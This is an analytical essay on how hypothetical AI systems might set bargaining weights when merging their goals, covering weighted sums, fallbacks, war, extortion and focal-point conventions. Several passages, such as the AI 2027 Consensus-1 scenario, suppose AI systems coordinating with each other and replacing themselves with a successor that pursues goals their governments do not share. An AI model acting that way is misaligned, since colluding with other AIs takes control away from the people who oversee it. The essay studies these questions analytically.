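# Fairness conventions or bargaining power: what would set the terms when AI systems merge their goals

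## What two AI systems have to settle when they merge their goals

In a goal merger, two or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems agree to replace their separate goals with one combined goal. Each system can rewrite its own goal to match the combined one, or the systems can jointly build a successor with that goal and hand over everything they control to it. Either way, the conflict ends because no system still pursues the old, incompatible goals. Before merging, the systems have to settle how much each original goal counts in the combined one. The multipliers that express this are called bargaining weights.

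In *trade or merge?*, an early statement of the idea posted to the SL4 mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) started with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a firm pursue their own ends. Dai argued that AI systems could merge without agency costs. Each side would need to check only once, while the successor was being built, that the successor would pursue the agreed goal. This seemed much easier than verifying what code a rival is already running. Dai also suggested that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

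*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes an example of two AI systems merging their goals. In one ending, an American and a Chinese superintelligence stop an arms race in 2029 by proposing that both governments replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 officially serves both nations but is actually a compromise between the two systems' own goals, which neither government shares. The scenario does not specify the terms of that compromise.

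Such mergers are hypothetical. LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, an entry on a discussion forum for AI risk and rationality, calls them a "proposed form of trade", and the forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* presents easy coordination by merging as a likely development, not an observed one. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the deal between the two superintelligences implausible because they are so unequal in power and negotiation would involve so much friction. Another difficulty is that today's language models contain no explicit goal that an engineer could extract and average with another. Defenders reply that two systems could still build a successor whose values are a compromise, even if neither could write its own values down.

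### Why the combined goal is usually a weighted sum

The theory requires each system's goals to be expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the system prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. An agreement between two systems is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no alternative would make one better off without making the other worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such results.

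Most writers on mergers give the successor a utility function of the form

$$w\,U_A + (1-w)\,U_B$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the utility functions of the two sides and $w$, between 0 and 1, is A's bargaining weight. The form goes back to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group has preferences that obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences obey them too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Then the group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of the members' functions.

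A geometrical argument leads to the same conclusion. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two players who commission one machine to act for both. Each policy the machine could follow corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the two players' expected utilities. Because the machine can also choose between policies at random, these points fill a region without dents. Through any point on the region's outer edge, one can therefore draw a straight line that has the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which the point maximises the weighted sum of the two utilities, so every efficient policy maximises some such sum.

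But "some" is all that efficiency delivers. As Critch pointed out, a machine that serves player 1 and disregards player 2 entirely is also Pareto optimal, though no two nations would sign up to it. Harsanyi's theorem is silent in the same way: in the words of Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, it "does not identify the weights". They add axioms that do fix them. Under their rule a planner scales each person's utility to run from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best, and then adds the results with equal weight. This is a rule for an impartial planner, however, and a system that could do better by fighting has no obvious reason to submit to one. (It also takes a stand on how to compare one side's utility with another's, which is a difficulty in its own right.)

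The weighted sum also requires both sides to hold the same beliefs. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined two AIs in front of a locked safe, each 90% confident in a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI. Each try costs a dollar, which is worth 2 in its best other use. Acting alone, each AI would try its own guess, for an expected value of 2.7. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

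The problem extends beyond averaging. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proved for a broad class of preferences that a planner who respects unanimous wishes must give somebody zero weight, unless there is a probability distribution that everyone regards as most plausible. Even a slight disagreement about which distribution is most plausible is enough to cause this. Critch's solution is to evaluate each player's utility by that player's own beliefs and to shift weight over time toward whichever player better predicted what the machine would observe. The agreement then includes a bet on whose predictions will be better, and the two sides bargain only over the initial weights. If they share beliefs, the weights stay constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

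### Equal weights and equal shares

It is tempting to think that a weight of 0.6 means 60% of the resources. It almost never does.

Suppose A and B divide 100 units of a resource, and each side's utility is the number of units it gets. Let $x$ be the number of units A receives and $w$ the weight on A's utility. The successor then chooses $x$ to maximise $wx + (1-w)(100-x)$. If $w$ is above one half, each unit moved from B to A raises the total, so A gets all 100 units whether its weight is 0.51 or 1. If $w$ is below one half, B gets everything. At exactly one half, every division scores the same, including 50/50 and 99/1, so equal weights don't ensure equal shares. Peitler and Schlag's equal-weight rule produces the same tie here.

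Now let each side's utility be the square root of its units, so that every further unit adds less than the one before. The best division then satisfies

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \sqrt{\frac{x}{100-x}}$$

and equal weights do give 50 units each. Unequal weights give unequal shares, but the numbers still don't match. If the two sides want A to end up with 58 units and B with 42, they have to set A's weight at about 0.54. Should they carelessly write 0.58 into the successor, A would get about 66 units.

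Conversely, very different weights can lead to the same shares. In an example from Critch, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and their robot can halve the cake or give all of it to one of them. Halving scores 20 whatever the weights. Giving Alice everything scores 30 times her weight, which beats 20 only if her weight exceeds two thirds. The same is true for Bob, so the robot halves the cake whenever Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would not change what either of them gets.

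This matters because writers often state terms loosely. A passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted on LessWrong, describes an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks merging into one that makes both in a "60-40 mix", because the first had a 60% chance of winning a war. The ratio is clear enough as a statement about shares, but if it were used as weights on linear utilities, the merged AI would make only paperclips.

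### Lotteries and direct divisions

With linear utilities, no choice of weights will make the successor pick a split in the middle, so the two sides have to write the split into the agreement by other means.

One option is a lottery, in which the two sides run a random draw they both trust before the successor has any goal. The successor receives A's goal with probability 0.58 and B's otherwise. A can then expect 58 units and B 42, although one of them will end up with nothing. The draw has to come first because a successor that already had a weighted-sum goal would never strictly prefer a random draw to the better of the two outcomes.

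Dai described a case in which two AIs could agree to merge only if a lottery decided between their goals. A paperclip AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and a staple AI has the same requirement for staples. Dividing the universe in half satisfies neither. A successor that maximised the sum of the two utilities would pursue whichever target was slightly easier to reach. The AI with the harder target would foresee this and refuse to merge. Each AI needs a roughly even chance of reaching its target, but a successor that follows standard expected-utility reasoning has no reason to hold a lottery. Dai took this as a sign that the usual definition of a rational agent is too narrow for systems that act on behalf of groups.

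The other means is a direct division, in which the agreement names the shares and the successor upholds them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) ends with three AIs dividing outer space 50/25/25 and building a new Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. If returns diminish, both sides will prefer a certain division to a lottery. With square-root utilities, a lottery that gives A a 58% chance of winning all 100 units, and B a 42% chance, is worth 5.8 to A and 4.2 to B, while a certain 58 and 42 units are worth about 7.6 and 6.5.

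Fixed shares also have drawbacks. In the passage by Alexander, a successor that cares about both products can use each resource for whatever it suits best, whereas two owners with separate territories would first have to trade. Harsanyi's theorem points to a second drawback, for a successor whose goal is to keep both sides as near as possible to 58 and 42. Suppose it has to choose between a safe plan that yields 49 units for A and 40 for B, and a fair coin toss for all 100. If utilities are linear, both sides prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 50. The successor would take the safe plan, because the toss is certain to leave one side with nothing. With any consistent goal that isn't a weighted sum of the two sides' utilities, a successor will sometimes choose an option that both its makers like less.

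### A war over 100 units

None of this accounts for what happens if the two sides fail to agree. Suppose A and B are again dividing 100 units, with linear utilities, and will go to war if they don't reach a deal. The war destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. Both sides know the odds of each side winning.

A side's disagreement payoff, or fallback, is what it gets if bargaining fails. Here, that is its chance of winning the war times 80. In case 1, A would win with probability 0.6, so the fallbacks are 48 for A and 32 for B. In case 2, A would win with probability 0.8, so they are 64 and 16. The surplus is what remains of the 100 units after subtracting both fallbacks. It is 20 in each case, the same amount the war would destroy.

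| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fallbacks (A, B) | 48, 32 | 64, 16 |
| Surplus | 20 | 20 |
| Shares for A that both sides prefer to war | between 48 and 68 | between 64 and 84 |
| A's gain or loss from a 50/50 split | +2 | −14 |
| B's gain from a 50/50 split | +18 | +34 |

The existence of a peaceful bargain doesn't depend on the particular numbers used here. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that both states would prefer to a risky and costly fight. But there are many such settlements. Every division in the ranges above is efficient and better for both sides than war, and the 58/42 division used earlier is just the one that gives each side in case 1 its fallback plus half the surplus.

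The equal split lies inside the range in case 1 and outside it in case 2. The dividing line is a 62.5% chance of victory, where A's fallback is worth 50 units. Above that, A has dominant bargaining power, meaning that it loses by accepting half. How much it loses depends on its attitude to risk. With a square-root utility, A would value an 80% chance of getting 80 units about as much as 51 units for certain, so it would have hardly any reason to prefer war to an equal split.

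Writers who expect power to set the terms look at the row of fallbacks. They think A's share should rise as its prospects in a war improve, so A should do much better in case 2 than in case 1. Others look at what each side expects the other to accept. A focal point is an outcome that each side expects the other to expect because it stands out, as 50/50 does in a way that 57/43 does not. A convention is a way of settling a recurring problem, which each side follows because it expects others to follow it. A fairness norm is a shared standard of what each side ought to get, which people may uphold even when doing so leaves them worse off. Other writers hold that refusing unfair terms is simply good strategy, because a system known to accept bad offers will receive them.

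In case 1 these views are fairly compatible, since A gains from the equal split, if only by 2 units. Case 2 raises problems for all of them. Anyone who predicts an equal split there has to explain why A would give up 14 units that it could expect to win by force. Appealing to power rules out anything below 64 for A, but it doesn't yet determine a point between 64 and 84, and B can destroy the 20 units just as surely as A can.

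## The view that power sets the terms

The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI come from Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an openly fanciful speculation that he posted on April Fools' Day. Humans built one AI, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy built the other, and the two meet midway. Alexander gave several reasons why they would rather not fight. Either might lose everything. Both would have to spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party. A losing superintelligence might also use scorched-earth tactics, possibly even destroying the universe. And if both AIs could work out in advance who would win, fighting would have little point.

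The two AIs could sign a treaty giving each half the universe, but Alexander thought they would prefer what he called a values handshake, in which they merge into one superintelligence that holds both sets of values "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)".

He wasn't committed to this rule. Later in the same post he imagined a pact among superintelligences in different universes, and suggested that its stronger members might choose to give the weaker ones extra weight. His reason came from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it pays a million dollars, but only to people who would have paid it $5 on heads. Someone who sees heads gains nothing by paying, but a designer would want an AI that pays, because it would do better on average. In the same way, an AI that happens to be strong might be generous to weak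 ones because it would have wanted that treatment had it been weak.

Dai's 2008 proposal left open how the two sides would set the weights. Writers on LessWrong developed a fuller argument over the following decade. In June 2017 Vladimir Slepnev, who writes there as cousin_it, posted *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. A reader objected that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, since neither could trust what the other said about its goals. Slepnev replied that war wastes resources and breaks out only when the two sides disagree about how it would go. Sufficiently rational agents, he wrote, would "agree about the likely outcome of war, and trade resources in that proportion".

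### From forecasts to terms

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither side will accept less than its fallback, because it could refuse the deal and get the fallback instead.
2. Capable systems will make the same forecast of a war between them, so they will agree on what the fallbacks are.
3. A system that concedes more than it has to ends up with less influence than one that doesn't.
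4. The terms of a merger will therefore follow the fallbacks.

Neither side will accept less than its fallback, almost by definition, but the shared forecast needs more support. Slepnev suggested that the two AIs could fight their war in 1% of the universe, or simulate it, and commit beforehand to accept the result. Another participant in the thread brought up Fearon's work on why states fight, in which a side that expects to bargain has a reason to exaggerate its strength and keep its real plans secret. Slepnev answered that B can respond to A's claim of a hidden advantage by committing to give A a larger share if the claim proves true, which gives A a reason to reveal the advantage. A critic replied that even mentioning a secret weapon helps the other side prepare for it. But if the two sides sign terms for every possible result before they exchange any secrets, B learns about the weapon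 only after it has agreed to give A a larger share for it.

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is much less confident that forecasts would agree. He uses the same model of war as the 100-unit example, including the destruction of 20% of the resources. He argues that nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of victory, that there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and that each side may bluff. Goldstein was writing about a war between AIs and humans, so some of his reasons, such as human overconfidence, have less force when both sides are AIs, but the lack of earlier wars would be just as much of a problem for them.

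Slepnev's argument doesn't require the forecasts to match exactly. In the running example, a deal is possible as long as A's and B's estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.25. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.4. They can't both be right, but A will accept no less than 64 units and B no less than 32, which leaves 4 of the 100 units to share. If B puts its chance at 0.5 instead, it will accept no less than 40, and no division of the 100 units will satisfy both.

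Agreeing on a forecast is also useless if the deal won't hold. In the discussion under the LessWrong post on AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, Dai gave the example of two countries that both know A would conquer B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nothing binds A to the result, A will attack whenever it loses the roll, which raises B's chance of conquest to 0.99, so B has no reason to roll. A merger deals with this problem, since after the handover there is no longer an A that could attack. Slepnev pictured the two AIs designing a joint successor, building it where both could watch, moving resources over gradually, and then shutting down. (A sceptic in the 2017 thread pointed out that an AI could still cheat at the moment when both are supposed to shut down. Slepnev replied that an AI could devise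 a very secure way of merging.)

The claim about influence is an argument from selection. In case 2, where A would win with probability 0.8, an A that settles for 50 units when it could have had 74 gives up about a third of what its goal could have gained. If many AIs merge in many rounds, the goals of such generous systems will shrink as a share of the whole. This seems right when mergers are repeated, but two AIs that merge into the only remaining power will do it once. Selection also favours anything that gets an AI good terms, not only military strength. An AI that bargains so hard that it often ends up at war will lose influence too.

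### Two rules that both follow power

Slepnev's comments contain two different predictions about how the terms follow the fallbacks. In the first, the sides divide the 100 units "in that proportion", meaning according to each side's chance of winning. The second came later in the thread, when a reader asked why anyone should merge with a paperclip AI that they could simply switch off. Slepnev answered that if fighting it would use up X in resources, they would do better to merge and devote half of X to paperclips.

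Slepnev's answer is to divide the surplus equally, so that each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains. If X is 20 units, the stronger side's fallback is 80, because it is sure to win, and the paperclip AI's is 0. The paperclip AI therefore gets 10 units, half of what the war would have destroyed. A division in proportion to the chances of winning would give it nothing.

Applied to the two cases of the running example, the rules give these results:

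| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fallbacks (A, B) | 48, 32 | 64, 16 |
| Division in proportion to strength | 60/40 | 80/20 |
| Gains over fallback (A, B) | 12, 8 | 16, 4 |
| Equal division of the surplus | 58/42 | 74/26 |
| Gains over fallback (A, B) | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

Both rules give A more in case 2 than in case 1, and both leave each side better off than war. They differ over the 20 units that peace saves. Under the proportional rule the stronger side takes most of the saving as well as most of everything else, while the other rule splits the saving down the middle. If A wins with probability $p$ and the war destroys $d$ units, A's share is $100p$ under the first rule and $p(100-d)+d/2$ under the second. The gap between them is

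$$d\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which comes to 2 units in case 1 and 6 in case 2. The rules coincide when the sides are evenly matched or when war destroys nothing. They come apart most when a strong side faces a weak one and the war would be ruinous. If war destroyed 90 of the 100 units, the proportional rule would still give A 80 units in case 2, but an equal division of the surplus would give it only 53.

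Goldstein also stresses that war becomes more likely when one side is gaining strength, because the other may prefer to attack before it falls behind. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will be 0.8 next year. B can expect 32 units if it fights today, but only 26 if it waits and then divides the surplus equally. B would therefore rather fight than wait, even though both sides would do better to merge immediately at 58/42 than to fight. A might reasonably object that those terms ignore the strength it is about to gain, and B might reasonably reply that next year's odds shouldn't affect a deal made this year.

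### Paying for the ability to do harm

Slepnev accepted the awkward consequence that the merged AI would give paperclips a higher priority if the paperclip AI "has a button that can nuke half of our utility".

The running example shows how large this effect can be. In case 2, suppose B builds a device that would destroy half of whatever A wins in a war. The device adds nothing to B's own prospects, so B's fallback stays at 16, but A's drops from 64 to 32. Under an equal division of the surplus, B's share rises from 26 to 42. B never has to use the device to get this. Writing $f_A$ and $f_B$ for the fallbacks, B's share under this rule is

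$$50+\frac{f_B-f_A}{2}$$

so costing A one unit in a war is worth exactly as much to B as winning one more unit itself.

Under the proportional rule, the result depends on what "strength" means. If it means the chance of winning, the device makes no difference and B still gets 20 units. If it means the size of the fallbacks, which are now 32 and 16, B gets a third of the total. Both meanings led to the same split before B built the device, and Alexander's "or whatever" doesn't specify which one applies.

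A reader of the thread pointed out that if the weaker AI gets better terms by making itself harder to defeat, it has a reason to invest in weapons and defences. Its rival then has a reason to respond, and the resulting arms race could turn into the war that the merger was meant to avoid. Slepnev replied that no race would take place, because the two AIs would foresee it, count all the predicted losses from it in the bargaining, and merge at once. That works if they meet before either has armed. But two AIs that grew up in different galaxies, as in Alexander's story, would have had plenty of time to prepare, and each would have known that its preparations might one day improve its terms. In the example above, B would gain by spending anything up to 16 units on the device.

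Supporters of merging on LessWrong concede that they have no good answer to this. About ten years after Dai's first posts, one of them wrote that people there had repeatedly failed to find a fair way to choose among efficient outcomes, and that the hardest part was distinguishing bargaining from extortion. In an ordinary bargain each side offers something the other wants, while an extortionist offers to refrain from harm it would otherwise have no reason to do. B's device looks like extortion, since setting it off would gain B nothing, whereas A would fight because it expected to win 64 units. But a rule that uses only the fallbacks gives the same answer whether or not the threat behind them is extortion. To exclude the device, the two sides would have to calculate A's fallback as though B didn't have it, which would mean relying on a standard of legitimate threats that doesn't come from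 power. Some writers reach a similar result by having A follow a policy of ignoring such threats.

### What the fallbacks leave open

Extortion makes it hard to decide which fallbacks to use. Even when both sides agree on the fallbacks, these only set the limits of a deal. The ranges of possible deals in the two cases overlap, so A could get 68 units in case 1 and only 64 in case 2, where it is stronger. The conclusion that a stronger A gets better terms therefore depends on a further assumption about who gets the surplus.

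Slepnev makes such an assumption in halving the surplus, X. The AI that is certain to win could offer the paperclip AI one unit instead of ten, and the paperclip AI would still do better than by fighting. The paperclip AI could also demand nineteen, and the stronger AI would do better to agree than to fight. Halving the surplus is attractive because the two sides' positions are symmetric, since either can destroy the surplus by refusing to agree. This argument would apply just as well if one side were a thousand times stronger than the other, so the equal split can't be a consequence of their relative strength.

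The proportional rule does not avoid this problem, although it replaces the war with a lottery at the same odds and saves the 20 units that fighting would destroy. In case 1, both sides would prefer to war any lottery that gave A between a 48% and a 68% chance of winning everything. The war's own odds stand out in that range, which may well be why people propose them, but B is just as able to walk away from a lottery that gives A 60% as from one that gives A 55%. When another participant in the 2017 thread asked what utility function a merged AI would have, Slepnev answered that it would be a weighted sum "with weights determined by bargaining". Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that bargaining between AIs was a very hard problem about which people knew almost nothing.

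A defender of the power view can drop the claim that power fixes an exact division and still keep much of the view. In case 2 the fallbacks rule out an equal split, which is the main point in dispute. And if A gets any fixed fraction of the surplus, whether a tenth or nine tenths, its share rises by 8 units for every ten points added to its chance of winning. The surplus might also go to whichever side can hold out longer, which is a kind of power. But this suggestion weakens the original claim, because the side that would lose a war may be the more patient one, and in some models of haggling an outside option has no effect unless it is good enough to take.

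How much the defender keeps depends on how destructive the war would be, because the range of possible deals is as wide as the amount the war would destroy. If a war in case 2 would destroy only 2 units, A must get between 78.4 and 80.4, and it hardly matters how the two sides divide the rest. Very unequal conflicts may be like this. Goldstein notes that the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power becomes extreme, and that explaining how humans treat an anthill doesn't require a model of bargaining. An AI that could defeat its rival with near certainty, while losing almost nothing, would have little reason to offer more than a token share. At the other extreme, if war would destroy 90 units, A could end up with anything from 8 to 98. Alexander's case against fighting is strongest when the loser could wreck the universe, but in that case the fallbacks rule out almost no division.

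## The view that shared conventions set the terms

When the fallbacks leave many divisions open, something else has to settle the terms. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave an influential account of what that might be in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He considered bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, but both prefer a deal to none. Each side then decides mainly by what it expects the other to accept. For example, A concedes because it thinks B won't, and B holds out because it thinks A will concede.

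At any division inside the range that both sides would accept, at least one side would have conceded more, and the other side knows it. As Schelling put it, "There is no resting place." He argued that bargainers still reach agreements because their expectations meet at an outcome that stands out from the rest. Each side would rather accept a less favourable deal than have none. If A expects B to hold out for a particular division, and B expects A to settle for it, both will accept it, even if whatever drew their attention to it favours one of them.

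### Nineteen stable divisions

The Nash demand game shows how much still depends on expectations. Suppose that A and B in case 1, whose fallbacks are 48 and 32, each demand a share at the same time, in whole units. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise they go to war.

If A expects B to ask for 42, A's best demand is 58. Asking for 59 would start a war, which is worth only 48 to A, and asking for 57 would get A one unit less. B's best reply to a demand of 58 is likewise 42. Game theorists call such a pair of demands a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its own demand alone. But the same reasoning works for 50 and 50, for 67 and 33, and for every other efficient division that gives both sides more than their fallbacks, which makes 19 divisions in whole units. Both sides demanding all 100 units and fighting is also an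 equilibrium, since neither could avoid the war without giving up everything.

As the units of division get finer, the number of equilibria grows without limit. Wagner, who studies bargaining as a process of learning, notes that this is true of almost all bargaining models and that there is no immediate reason to expect learning or evolution to lead to the fair division.

### Clues that favour one side

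Schelling tried out his idea on small, informal groups of people who could not talk to each other. He asked each person to claim a share of $100, and if the claims of two partners added up to more than $100, neither got anything. Of the 40 people he asked, 36 claimed $50.

People might choose an equal split just because it seems fair, so his lopsided puzzles are more telling. In one, two players each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both chose tails, B got the $3, and if they chose differently, neither got anything. Heads was the better outcome for A, but 15 of the 22 people in B's position chose it too, as did 16 of the 22 in A's. Schelling put this down to a habit of giving heads priority. (Later laboratory work found that such clues work well when the players' interests coincide but less reliably when they conflict, as Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020),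 in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report.)

Another of Schelling's puzzles is closer to a merger between unequal AIs. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax bill of $25 without talking. If their offers fell short, each would have to pay the full $25. Logically this is the same problem as dividing a sum of money, and an even split would have worked. But 12 of the 16 people he asked divided the bill in proportion to income, with $10 for the poorer person and $15 for the richer one. When he buried the incomes among details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an even split.

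A focal point can be an unequal split. If the most conspicuous fact about A and B is that A would win a war with probability 0.6, then 60/40 may stand out more than 50/50. Slepnev's proportional rule also recommends 60/40. On Schelling's account, though, the odds of war would set the terms only because both sides were paying attention to them, and some other conspicuous number could have served just as well.

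### Why greater intelligence may not help

Two superintelligences, A and B, could list every equilibrium in case 1 and agree precisely on the odds of war, but A would still not know which division B expects. B's expectation depends on what B thinks A expects, so there is no independent fact for A to work out first. Reading each other's code might not help. If each AI is programmed to predict the other's demand and ask for the rest, each needs the other's prediction before it can make its own. If B's program contains a fixed rule, such as always asking for half, A can learn what B expects, but only because B already had a rule, which did not come from A's intelligence.

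Harsanyi argued roughly that perfectly rational agents would choose a symmetrical division, because neither would concede more than it could expect from the other in its place. Schelling answered with an example in which two players divide $100 by giving 80 to A and 20 to B. B concedes the 80 because it expects A to demand it, A demands it because it expects B to concede, and both are right. It is hard to find a mistake in either player's reasoning. Schelling concluded that unless symmetry is part of the definition of rationality, it is just one of several competing clues that can lead players to expect the same division. In case 1, the positions aren't symmetrical to begin with.

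Intelligence could still help two systems to find a clue. Schelling thought that players do use such clues and that they should, since a player who ignores them will do worse. His best example for minds with no shared culture was a 1959 proposal by Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison to listen for alien signals at 1,420 megacycles. They chose this frequency because hydrogen emits radio waves at it, which every observer in the universe must know. Alexander's two AIs from different galaxies might look for a bargaining rule in the same way, but they would find several that are simple enough for an alien to think of. In case 1, an equal split gives A 50 units, an equal division of the surplus gives it 58 and a division in proportion to strength gives it 60.

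### The last move before a deadline

Schelling argued that open bargaining with a deadline comes down to guessing, even if the two sides can talk for as long as they like beforehand, as AIs that wanted to merge could. Suppose A and B have until midnight to agree, when a referee will read the offer each side has on record. Changing an offer takes some time, however short, so there is a last moment at which either side can start to change its offer. Each side must decide what to enter at that moment without seeing the other's final offer.

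The negotiation therefore ends in a Nash demand game, and either side can force that game by refusing to agree earlier. If both know that the final round would settle at 50/50, neither has a reason to accept less beforehand. As Isoni and colleagues note, this argument works by backward induction, or reasoning back from the end, so it applies only when there is a set deadline. Two AIs that could bargain forever would need some other reason to stop.

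Talking can still affect the result. If there is only one detailed proposal when time runs out, both sides may accept it simply because they have no other to agree on. The argument also assumes that both sides have the same moves available. Schelling imagined a turnstile that lets a player leave the room but not come back, with its last offer still standing. If A demands 67 units and leaves first, B can only take the remaining 33 or go to war. An AI that could prove it had irreversibly rewritten its own bargaining rule would be in a position much like A's.

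### How conventions arise without a shared culture

Many conventions are accidents of history. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young published a model of how a bargaining convention could arise among players who share no culture and know only a few past deals. The model has two populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each round, a randomly chosen member of one population plays the Nash demand game with a randomly chosen member of the other. Each player looks at a random sample of the other population's recent demands and makes the demand that would have done best against that sample. Occasionally a player makes a mistake or experiments, and demands something else.

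Suppose that, by chance, most recent records show landlords asking for 60. Tenants then do best by asking for 40, which gives landlords a reason to keep asking for 60. Eventually a run of mistakes will tip the populations into a different convention. When mistakes are very rare, the populations spend nearly all their time, over the long run, in the convention that is hardest to dislodge. Young proved that this convention is the equal split if both populations have the same attitude to risk, look at equally large samples, and get nothing when bargaining fails. If one population looks at larger samples, it ends up with more than half, because a few stray demands are less likely to sway it.

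AIs that could go to war would still get something if bargaining failed. Suppose instead that the two populations have the fallbacks of case 1 and have settled on 50/50. Each A-player then gains 2 units over war, and each B-player gains 18. Now some A-players start asking for 51. A B-player that still asks for 50 risks losing its gain of 18, but it can be sure of a gain of 17 if it asks for 49, so it will give way if more than 1 in 18 of the demands in its sample are for 51. If the B-players start asking for 51 instead, an A-player that gives way loses half of its gain of 2, so it will give way only if more than half of the demands in its sample are for 51.

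So stray demands move the convention in A's favour much more easily than in B's. The two pressures balance at 58/42, where each side gains 10 and gives way at 1 in 10. More generally, if the players have linear utilities and equally large samples, the most stable convention divides the surplus equally, which in case 2 means 74/26. Power shapes the convention here even though no player sees strength as a reason for getting more. LaCroix and O'Connor (2020), in *Power by Association*, likewise observe that some of the earliest work on the demand game showed how power could decide who gets more.

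This counts against the hope that evolution will lead unequal AIs to an equal split, but it has two limits. First, the long-run result depends on the kind of mistakes that players make. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, assumed that players depart from custom only in ways that would benefit them if enough others did the same, and found that a different convention may then prevail. Second, when mistakes are rare, populations may stay in a less stable convention for an enormous number of rounds, so AIs that merge only a few times would mostly follow whatever precedent came first.

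Precedent can favour one side even when nobody has more power. In *On the Origin of Convention*, Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995) had people choose, without communicating, among three ways of dividing a dollar: 60/40, 50/50 and 40/60. In the basic game, a pair earned money only if both chose the same division. In another version, a player who tried for 60 cents still got 30 if the pair failed to match.

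Some sessions put eight people in a single pool, where they could not tell one role from the other. Other sessions split fourteen people into two groups of seven, and each player always met someone from the other group. People can follow a rule like "the first group gets 60" only if they know which group they are in. The researchers' model implied that with two groups, the equal division or either unequal one could become a convention. Unequal conventions did emerge in the experiment, although all the players had the same choices and payoffs. Two AIs would always differ in some way that such a convention could be based on, since one of them will be older or will have opened the talks.

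### Proposals for a focal bargaining rule

Some writers have applied these ideas to agents with different values. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considered an extreme case in which the agents live in parts of the universe that can never affect one another. If they cooperate, it is because each takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. They can't exchange offers, so they must reach the same compromise independently.

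Treutlein suggested that the Nash bargaining solution might be a focal point for them. This is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. In case 1, with $x$ as A's share, it is the value of $x$ that maximises

$$(x-48)(68-x)$$

which is 58, the same as the most stable convention in the extended version of Young's model. The case for it as a focal point is that it follows from a few plausible axioms, which agents anywhere might discover and accept.

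In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld proposed that all such agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give each agent equal gains from the compromise. Treutlein agreed that the agents should maximise a weighted sum, but argued against finding the weights by putting all the utility functions on a common scale, for instance by giving them the same variance, because some agents might then do worse than they would without cooperating.

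The fallbacks matter, then, even among agents that have no way to fight. Treutlein left open how to define them. An agent's fallback might be what it gets when everyone pursues their own goals, or what it gets when everyone picks the fallback action that most improves their bargaining position. Two agents that both use the Nash solution but define the fallbacks differently will still fail to reach the same compromise. Schelling had a related worry that mathematicians might not share enough taste to converge on one solution. He suspected that the Nash solution appeals to game theorists partly because each expects the others to find it obvious, but he noted that the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had derived a different one.

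A participant in an online discussion of AI bargaining wanted people to create the focal point deliberately. The participant thought that future superintelligences would probably be successors of today's language models, and that their training might lead them to use particular bargaining solutions without reflecting on them. If developers can't rely on the AIs to reflect, they could choose a good solution, or even a random one, and train enough AIs to use it that later AIs would expect others to use it too. The participant guessed that a third of all AIs might be enough, or perhaps just those from the most prominent projects, and warned that it would be too late once the leading laboratories had finalized their training data.

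How many AIs would have to switch to change a convention depends on the rule and on who has to give something up. Suppose that AIs in case 1 normally split everything 50/50, and that developers want them to adopt 58/42. An A that asks for 58 gains 10 if B asks for 42, but goes to war if B asks for 50. An A that asks for 50 gains 2 whatever B does, so A should switch once more than a fifth of the Bs have switched. A B that asks for 42 always gains 10. If it asks for 50, it gains 18 if A also asks for 50 and nothing otherwise, so B should switch once more than four ninths of the As have. Replacing 58/42 with an equal split would be harder, because A would keep asking for 58 until more than four fifths of the Bs were asking for 50.

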